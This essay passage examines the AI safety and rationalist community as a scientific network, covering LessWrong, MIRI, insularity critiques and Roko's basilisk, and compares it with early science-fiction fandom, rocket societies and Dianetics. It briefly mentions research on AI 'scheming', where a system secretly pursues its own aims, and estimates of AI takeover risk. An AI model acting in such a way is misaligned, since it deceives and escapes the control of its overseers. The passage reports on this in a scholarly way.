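Mullins described four stages. At first a few scattered people work on similar questions with little coordination. They become a network when they start dealing mainly with each other, often after one of them has published a programme for the work. The network becomes a cluster when several of them gather in one or two places with students. Finally the students find jobs elsewhere and the subject turns into an ordinary specialty. Mullins thought that to get that far, a group needs an intellectual leader and an organiser who finds money and posts, though the same person may do both.

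Much of Crane's concept fits these networks. The Extropians who discussed AI in 1998 were scattered individuals. SL4 was a network, and *Creating Friendly AI* was its programme. Yudkowsky supplied ideas, while Emerson and others raised money. Clusters then formed around the Singularity Institute in California and Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and people have since found jobs in AI companies and universities.

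Mullins is most useful for explaining LessWrong's slump after 2013. The forum emptied partly because the network had become a cluster, in Mullins's sense, as leading members moved into offices and started to meet in person. From Crane's curve alone, one might conclude that the founding ideas had worn out, but the paper on corrigibility appeared in the middle of the slump.

Events did not follow the theory's order neatly. Yudkowsky and his backers founded the Singularity Institute within months of SL4's first message, so the organisation is almost as old as the network. Mullins's groups gained new members largely through graduate students, but the institute could not award degrees. His stages are also easy to fit in hindsight. One historian could reasonably date the cluster stage to Oxford in 2005, and another to Berkeley in 2011.

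### A movement that met resistance

In Crane's model, people hear of an idea and some adopt it, but nobody opposes it. Opposition is central to "A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements" (2005), which deals with groups that pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, who wrote it, borrowed much of their reasoning from studies of political movements.

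Frickel and Gross expect a movement to start when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main trends in their field. Its success depends on jobs, money and prestige, on places where supporters can meet and recruit, and on whether its leaders can present the cause in terms that appeal to the people they want to win over.

The history of the vocabulary shows that presentation mattered, most clearly in Bostrom's success in recasting Pascal's mugging for philosophers. Resistance also helps to explain why members built so much for themselves. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk created their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but may have deprived them of some of its strengths.

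Money could bring people in without persuading them first. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who had studied grants from the FTX Future Fund. The fund was the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and closed when his exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. Some of its grants released computer science professors from a term's teaching to do safety research. Ahmed said that recipients saw this as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. In the same interview, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society said that nonprofits associated with effective altruism were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. A map of who talked to whom would show little of this influence.

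Frickel and Gross's theory explains the movement's beginnings poorly. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom had no standing in AI in 1998, and prominent computer scientists such as Stuart Russell joined the argument much later. The theory also concerns scholars who want to change their own discipline. The Extropians had no such discipline, and could work on the subject for years before any professor opposed them.

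### Turner's network forum

The "network forum", a concept from media historian Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), suits Overcoming Bias better. A network forum can be a magazine, a conference or a computer system where people from several communities meet, work out a common language and leave with new allies. Turner applied the term to the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which Stewart Brand launched in 1968, and the WELL, an early online discussion system that Brand helped to start in 1985. Brand was good at bringing together people who would not otherwise have met, such as members of rural communes and computer engineers.

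Crane's weak ties carry ideas between groups. In Turner's account, people at a network forum also gain some of each other's prestige. This explains how the Oxford name on the masthead of Overcoming Bias lent standing to Yudkowsky as well as to the philosophers, an effect Crane's model leaves out. The contributors did not need to share a research problem to gain this standing, and most did not share one.

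A network forum needs a mixed group of participants, so the concept fits the blog's first months much better than it fits SL4, which Yudkowsky intended for people who already accepted the Singularity. The concept also leaves open whether the participants solve any problems. Brand's circle could succeed by making computers seem liberating, but people who wanted to build a safe AI also had to be right about how it would behave.

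### The epistemic culture of AI safety

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina used the term "epistemic culture" for the practices by which a group of researchers decides what it knows. She compared particle physicists with molecular biologists and found that their practices were very different. "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton, applies the idea to AI and examines which social, intellectual and organisational practices keep the AI safety community going.

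The team began in 2022 with the Future Fund, according to Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview, and looked at who did the kind of work it paid for. Princeton CITP, the university centre where the team worked, lists the four places they examined:

- **Online community-building**, meaning web forums and careers advice. The adviser 80,000 Hours ranked problems by how important, tractable and neglected they were, and ran a job board on which readers could look for work by cause.
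- **AI forecasting**, which gives people a number to quote when they argue about how soon powerful AI will arrive.
- **AI safety research**, much of which members posted on forums without peer review, and which others built on very quickly.
- **Prize competitions**, in which whoever puts up the money also chooses the question.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the 2024 paper an ethnography, a word that suggests long observation and interviews. Ahmed did interview people, but the interviews seem to belong mainly to a separate project on the daily work of alignment researchers, which Princeton CITP describes. The 2024 paper is closer to a survey of the community's institutions and publications.

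Ahmed found that many members had studied computing, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy, and that they tended to read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Some people wore effective altruist merchandise and told Ahmed they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. Crane would have had trouble classifying them, since they took part in the community's social life but may never have written a paper.

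Harvey saw a weakness in Crane's theory, which treats an idea as accepted once it has circulated through the college. Ahmed and colleagues address this by asking how the community came to treat its claims as knowledge when it had few journals of its own. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* summarises part of their answer as a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers should have to share their materials publicly and document how they checked their results, so that outsiders can challenge them.

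Professional scientists rely on reputation too. The economist Paul David (1997), in *Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'*, modelled researchers who adopt the opinions of the people they talk to, and showed that conforming can be a sensible way to protect their reputations. In the simplest such model, everybody occasionally copies a contact at random. If 30 of 100 equally connected people believe a claim at the start, there is a 30 percent chance that all 100 will end up believing it, whether or not it is true. David warned that consensus alone does not make a claim valid. He also distinguished between how freely members communicate and how open the network is to people of different backgrounds. Members of the lists and forums communicated very freely, but the surveys suggest that LessWrong's membership stayed narrow.

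Ahmed and colleagues' paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power, and the editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed each other's work. Metcalf, one of the editors, said that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative, or too quick to generalise about people. The editors thought this criticism showed how hard it is to publish on power in computing. It may also have been fair in some cases, and friendly reviewers were less likely to press it.

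The study's starting date is a bigger limitation. By 2022 the community had careers advisers, prizes and a billionaire's fund, so the study does little to explain why a few dozen people on a mailing list in 1998 took one another's claims seriously when they had nothing to gain from each other except discussion.

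## Was the community an open college or a closed school?

A few dozen people on a mailing list may have taken one another's claims seriously because they formed what Crane called a school. By 1997 outsiders were calling the Extropians a cult. That year *alt.culture*, a guide to the popular culture of the decade, had an entry on them, which led to a thread called "Extropian cult listing". On 16 June Bartley Troyan sent the list the version on the book's website, which described a "mini-cult of fewer than 500 members" with Max More as its guiding light and its own vocabulary, such as "de-animation" for death.

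Nobody quoted in Troyan's message took offence. One person, whose co-worker owned the book, thought "cult" was pretty accurate in the sense of a small group of like-minded people, and Troyan mainly recommended the website. The book was not a directory of cults, and its entry gave no sign that More controlled anybody. The group looked odd from outside, and its members, who had their own handshake, almost certainly knew it.

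Besides uncritical loyalty to a leader, Crane looked for more specific signs of a school: a refusal of outside judgement, an outlet that lets members avoid outside referees, and the expulsion of people who stray from the approved view.

### Loyalty to Yudkowsky

Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, wrote in 2012 that for many years the institute had been little more than a vehicle for Yudkowsky's research. His history of the field, posted on LessWrong, gave Yudkowsky more space than Hanson or Bostrom. He apologised for this and explained that he worked with Yudkowsky.

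Readers made fun of the post. One laughed out loud at a heading with Yudkowsky's name in it and complained that this was why people accuse members of worshipping him. Another objected to Muehlhauser's claim that the group was doing some of the most advanced work in decision theory anywhere. Muehlhauser evidently took some of the advice, since the post now says "interesting" instead of "advanced" and calls the young Yudkowsky "a bright kid" instead of "an exceptionally bright kid". The readers may have cared as much about the group's image as about accuracy, but they wanted less praise of their supposed leader.

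Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, went further than earlier critics in 2022 with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, posted on the EA Forum. He had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the subject, and came away thinking that Yudkowsky's track record was worse than he had realised. He left this method out of the post but explained it afterwards, accepting that readers needed it to judge how representative his examples were. He presumably wrote about deference because he thought people were deferring too much, so the post is evidence of deference in the community as well as dissent.

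The disagreement continued in 2025, when MacAskill reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, understood MacAskill to put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5 percent. MacAskill still thought that alarmingly high, though it is far lower than the book's title implies.

One critic on LessWrong thought the members were united by their assumptions. Much of the institute's work assumed that an AI would act on a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The critic said that Yudkowsky and almost everyone at the institute treated this as a core belief and regarded anyone who doubted it as a crackpot. The critic argued that all their examples of disaster required a machine that ignored the context of its instructions, and challenged them to find one that could still happen with a machine built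 to weigh a huge number of contextual constraints. This account fits a closed school fairly well, although the critic was able to make the case at length on the group's own forum.

### Outside judgement and the 2001 text

Muehlhauser's most serious criticism concerned *Creating Friendly AI*, which he called both frustrating and brilliant. He admired the new problems it addressed but found it disorganised and full of invented terms. He listed 34 works that it could have cited, from a 1952 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch to Hutter's work on ideal agents. Several dated from 2000 or 2001, so Yudkowsky could easily have missed them, but most had been available for years, including three by Good.

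Muehlhauser thought these faults still marked Yudkowsky's independent writing in 2012. As late as January 2006, Yudkowsky explained his lack of references by writing that there were "no existing major works to cite".

*Creating Friendly AI* introduced so many new terms that Yudkowsky supplied a glossary of about 46 pages. The text opens with praise from Drexler and from Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI that he had read in many years. Both men moved in the same circles as Yudkowsky, so their praise could not replace a referee's report. Praising the text did not stop Goertzel from criticizing the institute nine years later, when he complained that he had never found a clear argument for its main fear.

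From 2005 to 2007, Yudkowsky worked at various times with three colleagues on the institute's research into the mathematics of powerful AI, and they published almost none of it. Muehlhauser explained that this was partly because they feared speeding up AI research before safety research had caught up. Withholding the results kept them from critics as well as from people who might have built AI recklessly.

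The institute then changed course. In March 2012 Muehlhauser reported that it had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than it had published from 2001 to 2011. He was describing his own management and gave no totals, so the rise may have started from very little. But in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he cited a result from a workshop in November 2012, on how a reasoning system can assign probabilities to mathematical statements. One of the participants had since presented it at Harvard and was writing a journal article. Muehlhauser was speaking to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who was not a referee but was a sceptic the institute had reason to satisfy. Karnofsky asked whether this kind of work was likely to have any direct effect on how AI turned out, and whether the institute was aiming at the right people.

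Members' interest in earlier work did not grow as quickly. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, his timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser stressed that the arguments had not appeared all at once in a few minds. One commenter doubted that the timeline had been worth Muehlhauser's time, since most members probably had no strong interest in history for its own sake.

### Publishing without referees

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum fit Crane's third mark best, because members can publish there without referees. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported around the end of 2025 that researchers must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, which usually means posting good work on LessWrong first, and that a job in alignment research is not enough. A journal, by contrast, will consider a paper by someone its editors have never heard of.

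In a 2023 post on LessWrong, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described the answers he tended to hear when he asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual places. They did not know how to write machine-learning papers, they were too busy, or everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Only the third reason would have worried Crane, because it suggests a closed group.

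Defenders of the forums mainly cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science has also become unreliable. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many now use ChatGPT to do their reviews that ICML, a major conference, has condemned the practice. Machine-learning researchers generally now put papers online before review, so safety researchers are less unusual in doing so than they were in 2001.

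The drawback is that members can miss what others already know. Specialists in language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do, take little part in mainstream conferences and keep rediscovering existing methods. Muehlhauser had made much the same complaint about a text written a quarter of a century ago.

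A 2025 paper that Transformer quotes compares research on AI "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape language research of fifty years ago, when researchers read too much into what the animals did. The writers feared that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI could make the same mistake. They took the risk seriously and wanted more rigorous evidence for it.

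Members also tend to live and socialise together in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and they rely on the same few donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, so the best-known complaint about the field's insularity came from a publication within the field.

Insiders had already complained that the community was too insular and relied too much on theoretical argument. These were the main criticisms in a survey of 17 prominent safety experts, which Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described two years later, in the spring of 2026. By the time of the survey, members had spread far beyond the forums. Paul Christiano, for example, had left OpenAI, founded a safety nonprofit, and then joined a US government agency that tests AI. Crane would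 have expected such moves to bring in outside ideas. Daniel Filan, one of the 17, was uneasy about members' influence in AI companies, and said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

The 2026 article calls for a mass movement that would also take up jobs, surveillance and children's safety. The commentator Anton Leicht replied that such a movement might drop extinction risk, the concern it was supposed to promote, and damage the field's credibility as a source of expertise. He admitted that he had no solution to the huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else. This dispute is about the public, though. Crane's college needed to be open only to other scholars, and the algebraists she studied had no popular following.

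### The banned topic

The best-known case of suppression on LessWrong began in 2010, when a user called Roko posted a thought experiment now known as Roko's basilisk. In it, a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped create it, and foreseeing this punishment was supposed to give people a reason to help. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject. Singler (2016), in *dont read this post*, reproduces part of the forum's notice, according to which the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers and "All comments on the banned topic will be banned."

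The ban counts against the forum's openness, since it stopped members from explaining in public why the argument fails. But it is a poor match for Crane's sect expelling a heretic, because Roko had pushed the forum's own ideas about prediction and choice further than its leaders wanted, rather than questioning the approved view. Also, according to the notice, harm to readers was enough to justify the ban even if the argument was wrong. The ban failed in any case, and by 2016 the basilisk was the subject of a paper at a conference on religion.

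Critics who rejected the group's conclusions generally had an easier time. One member posted the opening fifth of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an outsider's attack on the whole effort to reduce AI risk. The member strongly disagreed with many parts but could not easily recall a better essay by an outsider, and urged others to engage with it. But low scores can drive people away without a ban, and nobody knows how many critics left for that reason.

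### Comparisons with religion

Beth Singler, an anthropologist then at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion, found the basilisk interesting because it resembles Pascal's wager, with a machine in place of God and its punishment in place of hell. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, she argued that expecting a Singularity with a will of its own can be a form of "implicit religion", meaning commitments that function as a religion for people who don't consider themselves religious. She said in an interview for The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* that it was odd to find this in an "explicitly secular community".

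Singler's argument concerns the form of an idea and people's reactions to it. She later studied LessWrong mainly by reading it without taking part, which shows what members wrote but not how many of them shared the fear. An argument resembling Pascal's could circulate just as well in an open college as in a closed school.

Dale Carrico, who taught at Berkeley, made a more political case on his blog, Amor Mundi. In *Superlative Church* (2007), he argued that a shared enthusiasm for one particular future holds transhumanists together. Anyone who questions that future seems to threaten their identity, so they mistake criticism for persecution. He said they also stop experimenting with ideas to protect the group's solidarity, and so had spent two decades predicting total change while repeating the same list of technologies and admiring the same visionaries. He objected to these believers seeing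 themselves as champions of science, not to faith itself. He insisted that he was describing a tendency of the group, which could do harm even if every member had good democratic intentions.

The transhumanist Giulio Prisco then supported Carrico's point by comparing his "RobotGodphobia" to homophobia, though Prisco added that the suffering was not comparable. But the community also engaged with its critics more openly than a sect would have. Prisco was arguing at length in the comments on a critic's blog, and that same month the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded, reprinted a critique by Carrico. *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (Carrico, 2007) called the belief in god-like technology fundamentally undemocratic.

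Elsewhere on Amor Mundi, Carrico called Yudkowsky a "would-be Singularitarian guru" and a high priest awaiting the Robot God. A writer in The New Atlantis who enjoyed one of Carrico's attacks on transhumanism still thought the cult comparison "not entirely wrong, but mostly", and added that constant talk of "Robot Cultists" made Carrico sound as insular as his targets. His later version for an academic journal, *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013), was calmer. In it he distinguished actual devices and their varied uses from "technology" as a myth that hides political choices.

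The most careful exchange took place in the comments on Amor Mundi, between one of Carrico's allies and a commenter called Utilitarian. The ally defined a cult as a group with a leader whom nobody can challenge and whom members consider infallible. Utilitarian listed nine people, including Kurzweil, Bostrom, Minsky and Yudkowsky, and said it was hard to pick out a single guru because they often criticised one another. Utilitarian admitted that Kurzweil, Goertzel and Yudkowsky had too many uncritical fans, but thought the Singularity Institute would succeed only if it attracted so many able people that Yudkowsky's later contributions became relatively unimportant.

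The ally asked whether Utilitarian realised how much this sounded like "cultspeak". Members can't disprove that charge if every answer they give counts as a symptom. But the ally did have one piece of evidence, a 2004 post recalled from memory, in which an SL4 subscriber expressed remorse for having almost destroyed the world the previous Christmas by trying to program an AI. Nobody on SL4 seemed to find this outrageous. Utilitarian agreed that an amateur had close to zero chance of destroying the world this way. If the ally remembered the post correctly, SL4 in 2004 was closer to a closed school than the wider group of people on Utilitarian's list was.

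In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the Extropians, the rationalists, the effective altruists and four related movements overlap in their members and values, inherit much from twentieth-century eugenics, and have encouraged companies to build AI systems too general to be tested properly for safety. This criticism concerns the movements' ancestry and aims, so its strength does not depend on whether their members published in refereed journals.

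### Whether a closed group can be right

One of Carrico's readers complained that he had never explained what was wrong with being like a cult. The reader thought a group was good or bad because of what it did, however it was organised. That is correct as far as truth is concerned, because a group's isolation or outside connections don't determine whether its beliefs are right. But closure affects how much an outsider can learn from members' agreement.

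Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that anyone who examines it carefully judges it correctly 70 percent of the time. If five people examine it separately and all accept it, the odds that it is true are

(0.7 / 0.3)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 69 to 1

If one of five people examines a claim and the other four take that person's word, the odds that the claim is true are only about 2.3 to 1, and they stay there however many more people do the same. The members of these lists and forums fell somewhere between independent judgment and deference, since they had read the same essays but argued about them. Utilitarian wanted a better source of independent opinion and offered to pay for a survey of professional AI researchers, similar to the surveys climate scientists use.

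The claims have to be judged on the arguments for them. Carrico attacked those arguments too, pointing out that theologians had never reconciled God's omnipotence with his omniscience, a difficulty that would carry over to a machine with both powers. But a machine could be dangerous merely by outmatching people, which requires neither power.

The reactions of other scientists are no better as a test, because the main arguments predate both the earlier suspicion and the more recent interest. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Transformer that academics used to view people who worried about existential risk with suspicion, as if they were "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students.

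### Did closure help the idea survive?

Good wrote in 1970 that he hoped people would thoroughly discuss safeguards for superhuman machines by 1980, and he called for an association to do it. By Muehlhauser's reckoning, nobody founded one until the Extropy Institute or, on a stricter view, the Singularity Institute in 2000. Minsky and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff both wrote about such machines in the 1980s, but no group formed to pursue their ideas. So the idea could stay in print for decades without anyone developing it, and it probably needed a group that would keep discussing it.

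It is harder to say whether the group also had to be closed. Krueger remembers that most academics thought the subject very fringe, so someone who depended on referees and hiring committees would have had good reason to drop it. The lists gave such people a place to keep discussing it. But the Extropians and Overcoming Bias did this while admitting sceptics, and SL4, which had the strictest entrance test, faded within a few years. LessWrong, which let in anyone who would read the essays, recruited far more people. SL4 had other troubles, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it gives little support to the view that shutting out doubters kept the idea alive.

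Members had a different reason for keeping quiet in public. According to Transformer, they feared that attention would start a race to build the machines they were worried about. They had a point, because Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* popularized the idea and helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. By 2026 the race had started anyway, and even Yudkowsky and Soares were appealing to the public. In February they met Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices in Berkeley, and in March Soares spoke at a San Francisco protest against the AI race.

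## What did print networks achieve before the internet?

Amateurs organised around far-fetched technology long before e-mail. In the 1920s and 1930s, writers, students and out-of-work engineers formed societies to plan trips to the Moon. In America and Britain, many of them found one another through science-fiction magazines.

### Letters with addresses

Hugo Gernsback, who sold radio equipment and published radio magazines, launched *Amazing Stories*, the first magazine devoted to science fiction, in April 1926. He printed readers' letters with their full addresses, as he already did in his radio magazines, so that readers could write to one another directly. Steve Davidson, the magazine's current publisher, says in Michigan Public's *Before sci-fi was everywhere, this pioneering magazine championed 'scientifiction'* (2026) that Gernsback wanted a community that would buy the magazine and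 write for it.

For readers in remote places, a printed letter might be the only way to find other fans. In Astounding Stories' *The Readers' Corner* (1931), Ben Smith of Box 444, Billings, Montana, praised a serial and asked the editor to publish his letter because he wanted "to get in touch with some other Science-Fiction fans". Justine Larbalestier has reproduced letters from the magazine's letter column in 1938 and 1939, when readers were arguing about women in science fiction and the editor was still printing their addresses.

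Letter pages were common in the pulps, which were cheap fiction magazines, but the science-fiction pulps gave them an unusual amount of space, according to *Pulp Science* (Vint, 2012), a review of a history of the period. The letter writers soon formed clubs. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Palmer, Raymond A* dates organised fandom to early 1929, when Raymond Palmer and Walter Dennis created the Science Correspondence Club to unite the small local groups. Its magazine, *The Comet*, began in May 1930 and is the first known science-fiction fanzine, an amateur magazine that enthusiasts produce and send by post. Louis Russell Chauvenet, a fan, coined the word ten years later, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. In 1939 perhaps a hundred people went to New York for the first World Science Fiction Convention.

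### How an amateur press association worked

In an amateur press association, every member publishes, whereas a fanzine has an editor who chooses what to print. Each member writes a few pages, makes enough copies for the whole group and posts them to one member, the central mailer. The central mailer sorts the copies into identical bundles, adds a contents list and posts one bundle to each member. In *A Network and its Ephemera before the Internet*, Prickman compares the result to a computer network on paper.

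Using a central mailer saved a great deal of postage. If 65 people each wrote to all the others, they would send 65 × 64 = 4,160 packets. If one of them acted as central mailer, the other 64 would each send one packet and receive one back, for a total of 128. But every member still had to print a copy for everyone else, so each new member made more work for all the existing ones.

The Fantasy Amateur Press Association, the first to be run by science-fiction fans, started in 1937 with 21 names and reached its limit of 50 by November 1938, according to Strange Horizons (2012). It later raised the limit to 65, and in the 1950s and 1960s its waiting list was longer than its membership. One mailing in 1962 ran to 1,219 pages. If all 65 places were full, the members had printed about 79,000 pages for it, which is one good reason to limit membership.

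The association sent out a bundle every three months, and members answered each other in the next one. In an example Prickman gives from another association, Wally Stoelting asked Burnett Toskey why he had disliked Stoelting's poems. Toskey replied a few months later that Stoelting seemed to have forgotten to put ink in the duplicator, and that he did not like any poetry. Members in a hurry could exchange private letters within a week or so, but then nobody else could follow the argument. On a mailing list, they could reply quickly and everyone else could still read the exchange. Bostrom and Yudkowsky exchanged five messages on the Extropians list between 4 and 7 December 1998. The same exchange would have taken a year in quarterly bundles.

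The delay did not calm people down. In January 1944 Walter Daugherty contributed an article called "To Hell with You, Larry T. Shaw". Shaw answered him point by point in the next mailing with a six-page piece called "Rats Will Eat You, Walter J. Daugherty".

Members developed plenty of slang, including "egoboo", the pleasure of being praised, and "minac", the minimum activity needed to keep one's place. Several members became professional writers, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *FAPA* lists the novelists Frederik Pohl and Robert Silverberg among them. A later association for comics fans published drawings by Frank Miller when he was still at school, and some of its other members founded Dark Horse Comics.

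Paper also made it easy to leave people out. Around 1960 a small association grew tired of three fans who were trying to join every group. Its members announced that it was dissolving, then told everyone except those three that it would continue in secret under another name.

The Fantasy Amateur Press Association had 65 members, about the size of one of Price's invisible colleges. Members exchanged rough work and dropped anyone who stopped contributing, but they had no problem to solve. In many associations, people rarely discussed science fiction and wrote about their jobs and love affairs instead. Fans kept the habit when the technology changed, and in the 1980s they were logging on to General Electric's computer network after eleven at night, when it was cheapest. The Fantasy Amateur Press Association is still active.

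### Three societies for reaching the Moon

The rocket societies had a problem to solve that few professional scientists would work on. Winter (1983), in *Prelude to the Space Age*, found that most scientists of the 1920s and 1930s were ashamed to speculate about space travel in case their colleagues took them for cranks.

The German society, the Verein für Raumschiffahrt, began in Breslau on 5 July 1927. The local court refused to register the name, on the grounds that "the word space-travel does not exist in the German language". It relented when the founders agreed to define the word in their articles of association.

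The society had 500 members within a year and more than 1,000 soon after September 1929. About a fifth of the early members were engineers. Anyone who signed up three others received an autographed picture of Max Valier, a popular lecturer on rockets, and anyone who signed up ten received a signed copy of his book. Donations came from as far away as South West Africa. By 1929 the society could no longer afford both its journal, *Die Rakete*, and its experiments, so it gave up the journal. Phillip Cleator, who later founded the British society, wrote that more than 600 members left at once. People in Berlin could watch the rockets, but the journal had been everyone else's only real link with the society.

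In September 1930 the remaining experimenters rented an abandoned army site in Berlin for $4 a year. Rudolf Nebel, who ran it, talked companies into giving him materials, and unemployed craftsmen worked in return for free rooms. In May 1931 one of the group's rockets broke loose from its test stand and rose 60 feet. A year later the group had made 87 flights and more than 270 ground tests, and its better rockets were reaching about a mile up.

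The American Interplanetary Society grew directly out of Gernsback's magazines. Eleven men and one woman founded it on 4 April 1930 in the New York apartment of G. Edward Pendray, a newspaper reporter. Nine of the twelve wrote science fiction or worked for Gernsback. They expected a few public meetings and newspaper articles to be enough to win support for space flight. In its first year the society answered 103 inquiries and gained 39 members from them. One inquiry came from a ship at sea, and Winter thinks the writer must have been Robert Heinlein, then a naval officer and later one of the best-known authors in science fiction.

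American rocket enthusiasts learned to build rockets by visiting people who already could. Pendray and his wife went to Berlin in April 1931 and watched a small motor fire. Pendray spoke poor German and his host, Willy Ley, spoke little English, so they relied on drawings. The Americans' first rocket followed a German design and cost $49.40. Its cooling jacket was a cocktail shaker that a chocolate-milk company had given away, and a saucepan held the parachute, which Mrs Pendray had sewn.

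Back in New York, Pendray wrote in the society's May bulletin that nobody had yet flown a liquid-fuel rocket. The physicist Robert Goddard had been flying them since 1926 but had kept his work secret, and he corrected Pendray in the June–July issue. Goddard was far ahead of any society, but Winter judges that he had little technical influence because he refused to share his findings. The best argument for the amateurs' way of working is that other people could use what they learned.

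The British society began even more slowly. Cleator, a young engineer near Liverpool, read about the American one in the letter column of the April 1931 issue of *Wonder Stories*, another Gernsback magazine, and wrote to New York that August. Two years later he published an appeal for members in a Liverpool newspaper, and almost nobody answered. A reporter then got the story on the front page of the *Daily Express*, many readers wrote in, and 15 people became founding members in October 1933. An 1875 law against making explosives privately prevented the British from building rockets, so they designed a Moon ship on paper instead.

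### What the state added

The German army gave its own rocket programme the equivalent of $50,000 a year from December 1930, about a thousand times what the first American rocket had cost. In the spring of 1932, three officers visited the Berlin site in civilian clothes. They wanted to know how thrust changed over time and how much fuel a motor used, but the society lacked the instruments to measure either properly. That August, the society demonstrated a rocket for the army. The rocket rose about 100 feet, turned sideways and crashed in a forest.

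The army was still willing to pay for serious work if the experimenters did it in secret on army land. Nebel refused, but Wernher von Braun, a student who had been helping at the site, joined the army's programme that autumn. Several others followed him, and their work led to the V-2, the missile that Germany fired at London and Antwerp. The society had collapsed by January 1934, when Cleator flew to Berlin and found some dilapidated buildings. Later that year he told Pendray that someone was opening his letters from Germany. His correspondents had asked him to use plain envelopes and avoid the word "rocket".

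In America the government got involved later and did less damage. In December 1938 James Wyld, a member of the society, successfully tested an engine that cooled itself by passing its fuel around the combustion chamber before burning it. The engine ran for about 13 seconds and was almost cool to the touch afterwards. Three years later Wyld and three other members founded a company to develop it under a navy contract, and the company's engines later powered the first aircraft to break the sound barrier. The society, by then renamed the American Rocket Society, had more than 20,000 members when it merged into the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics in 1963. The British society has also survived.

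Work outside the amateur societies also led to large rockets. Frank Malina's research team at the California Institute of Technology started independently in 1936, though it followed the American society's work. Winter thinks the societies' greatest contribution was to prepare a generation to accept space flight. That is hard to measure, and the engineers they trained are stronger evidence of their influence. Ideas and enthusiasm spread well by post, but progress on engines came from people working side by side and, eventually, from public money.

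### Two doctrines from the same magazine

Science-fiction readers also took up ideas about the mind. Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-born engineer, set out a system called general semantics in *Science and Sanity* (1933). He thought people make many of their worst mistakes by confusing words with the things they stand for, and summed this up as "the map is not the territory". In 1938 he founded an institute in Chicago to teach people to avoid the confusion. Many science-fiction fans first came across his ideas in 1945, when *Astounding* serialised A. E. van Vogt's novel *The World of Null-A*, whose hero has trained himself to think this way.

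General semantics never became a mainstream academic subject, but its institute still exists and its vocabulary lasted. More than sixty years after Korzybski's book, Yudkowsky used "map" and "territory" in the Sequences to explain the difference between a belief and reality, and both terms are now common on LessWrong.

John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, was unusually close to his readers. In 1948 a fan called Richard Hoen sent him a review of the November 1949 issue, with titles and authors. *Time*, which put the magazine's circulation at 80,000, reported that Campbell printed the letter and joked that Hoen must be on another time track. Campbell then set about making the review come true, and the November 1949 issue included Heinlein's story "Gulf", as Hoen had described.

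Campbell promoted Dianetics with the same energy. In May 1950 he published a long article on it by L. Ron Hubbard, one of his regular authors. Hubbard claimed that the mind stores painful experiences as "engrams", which cause irrational behaviour and illness. He said a patient could erase engrams by reliving the experiences with a partner, the "auditor". Anyone with Hubbard's book and a willing friend could begin at home, so the practice spread quickly. Van Vogt, who had done much to promote general semantics, ran the Dianetics centre in Los Angeles.

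Psychologists attacked Hubbard's claims, and the medical director of his foundation resigned within months. Campbell left in 1951, and the foundation soon went bankrupt. Hubbard still went on to launch Scientology, whose first church dates from 1953. He later taught members to cut themselves off from "suppressive persons", his term for the movement's enemies. By then the movement had all the features Crane attributes to a school.

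General semantics and Dianetics reached many of the same readers through the same magazine and novelist, but only Dianetics became a sect, so the medium cannot explain the difference. Korzybski's followers could disagree with him and still call themselves students of general semantics, while Hubbard controlled who could practise Dianetics and in what form.

### From space colonies to nanotechnology

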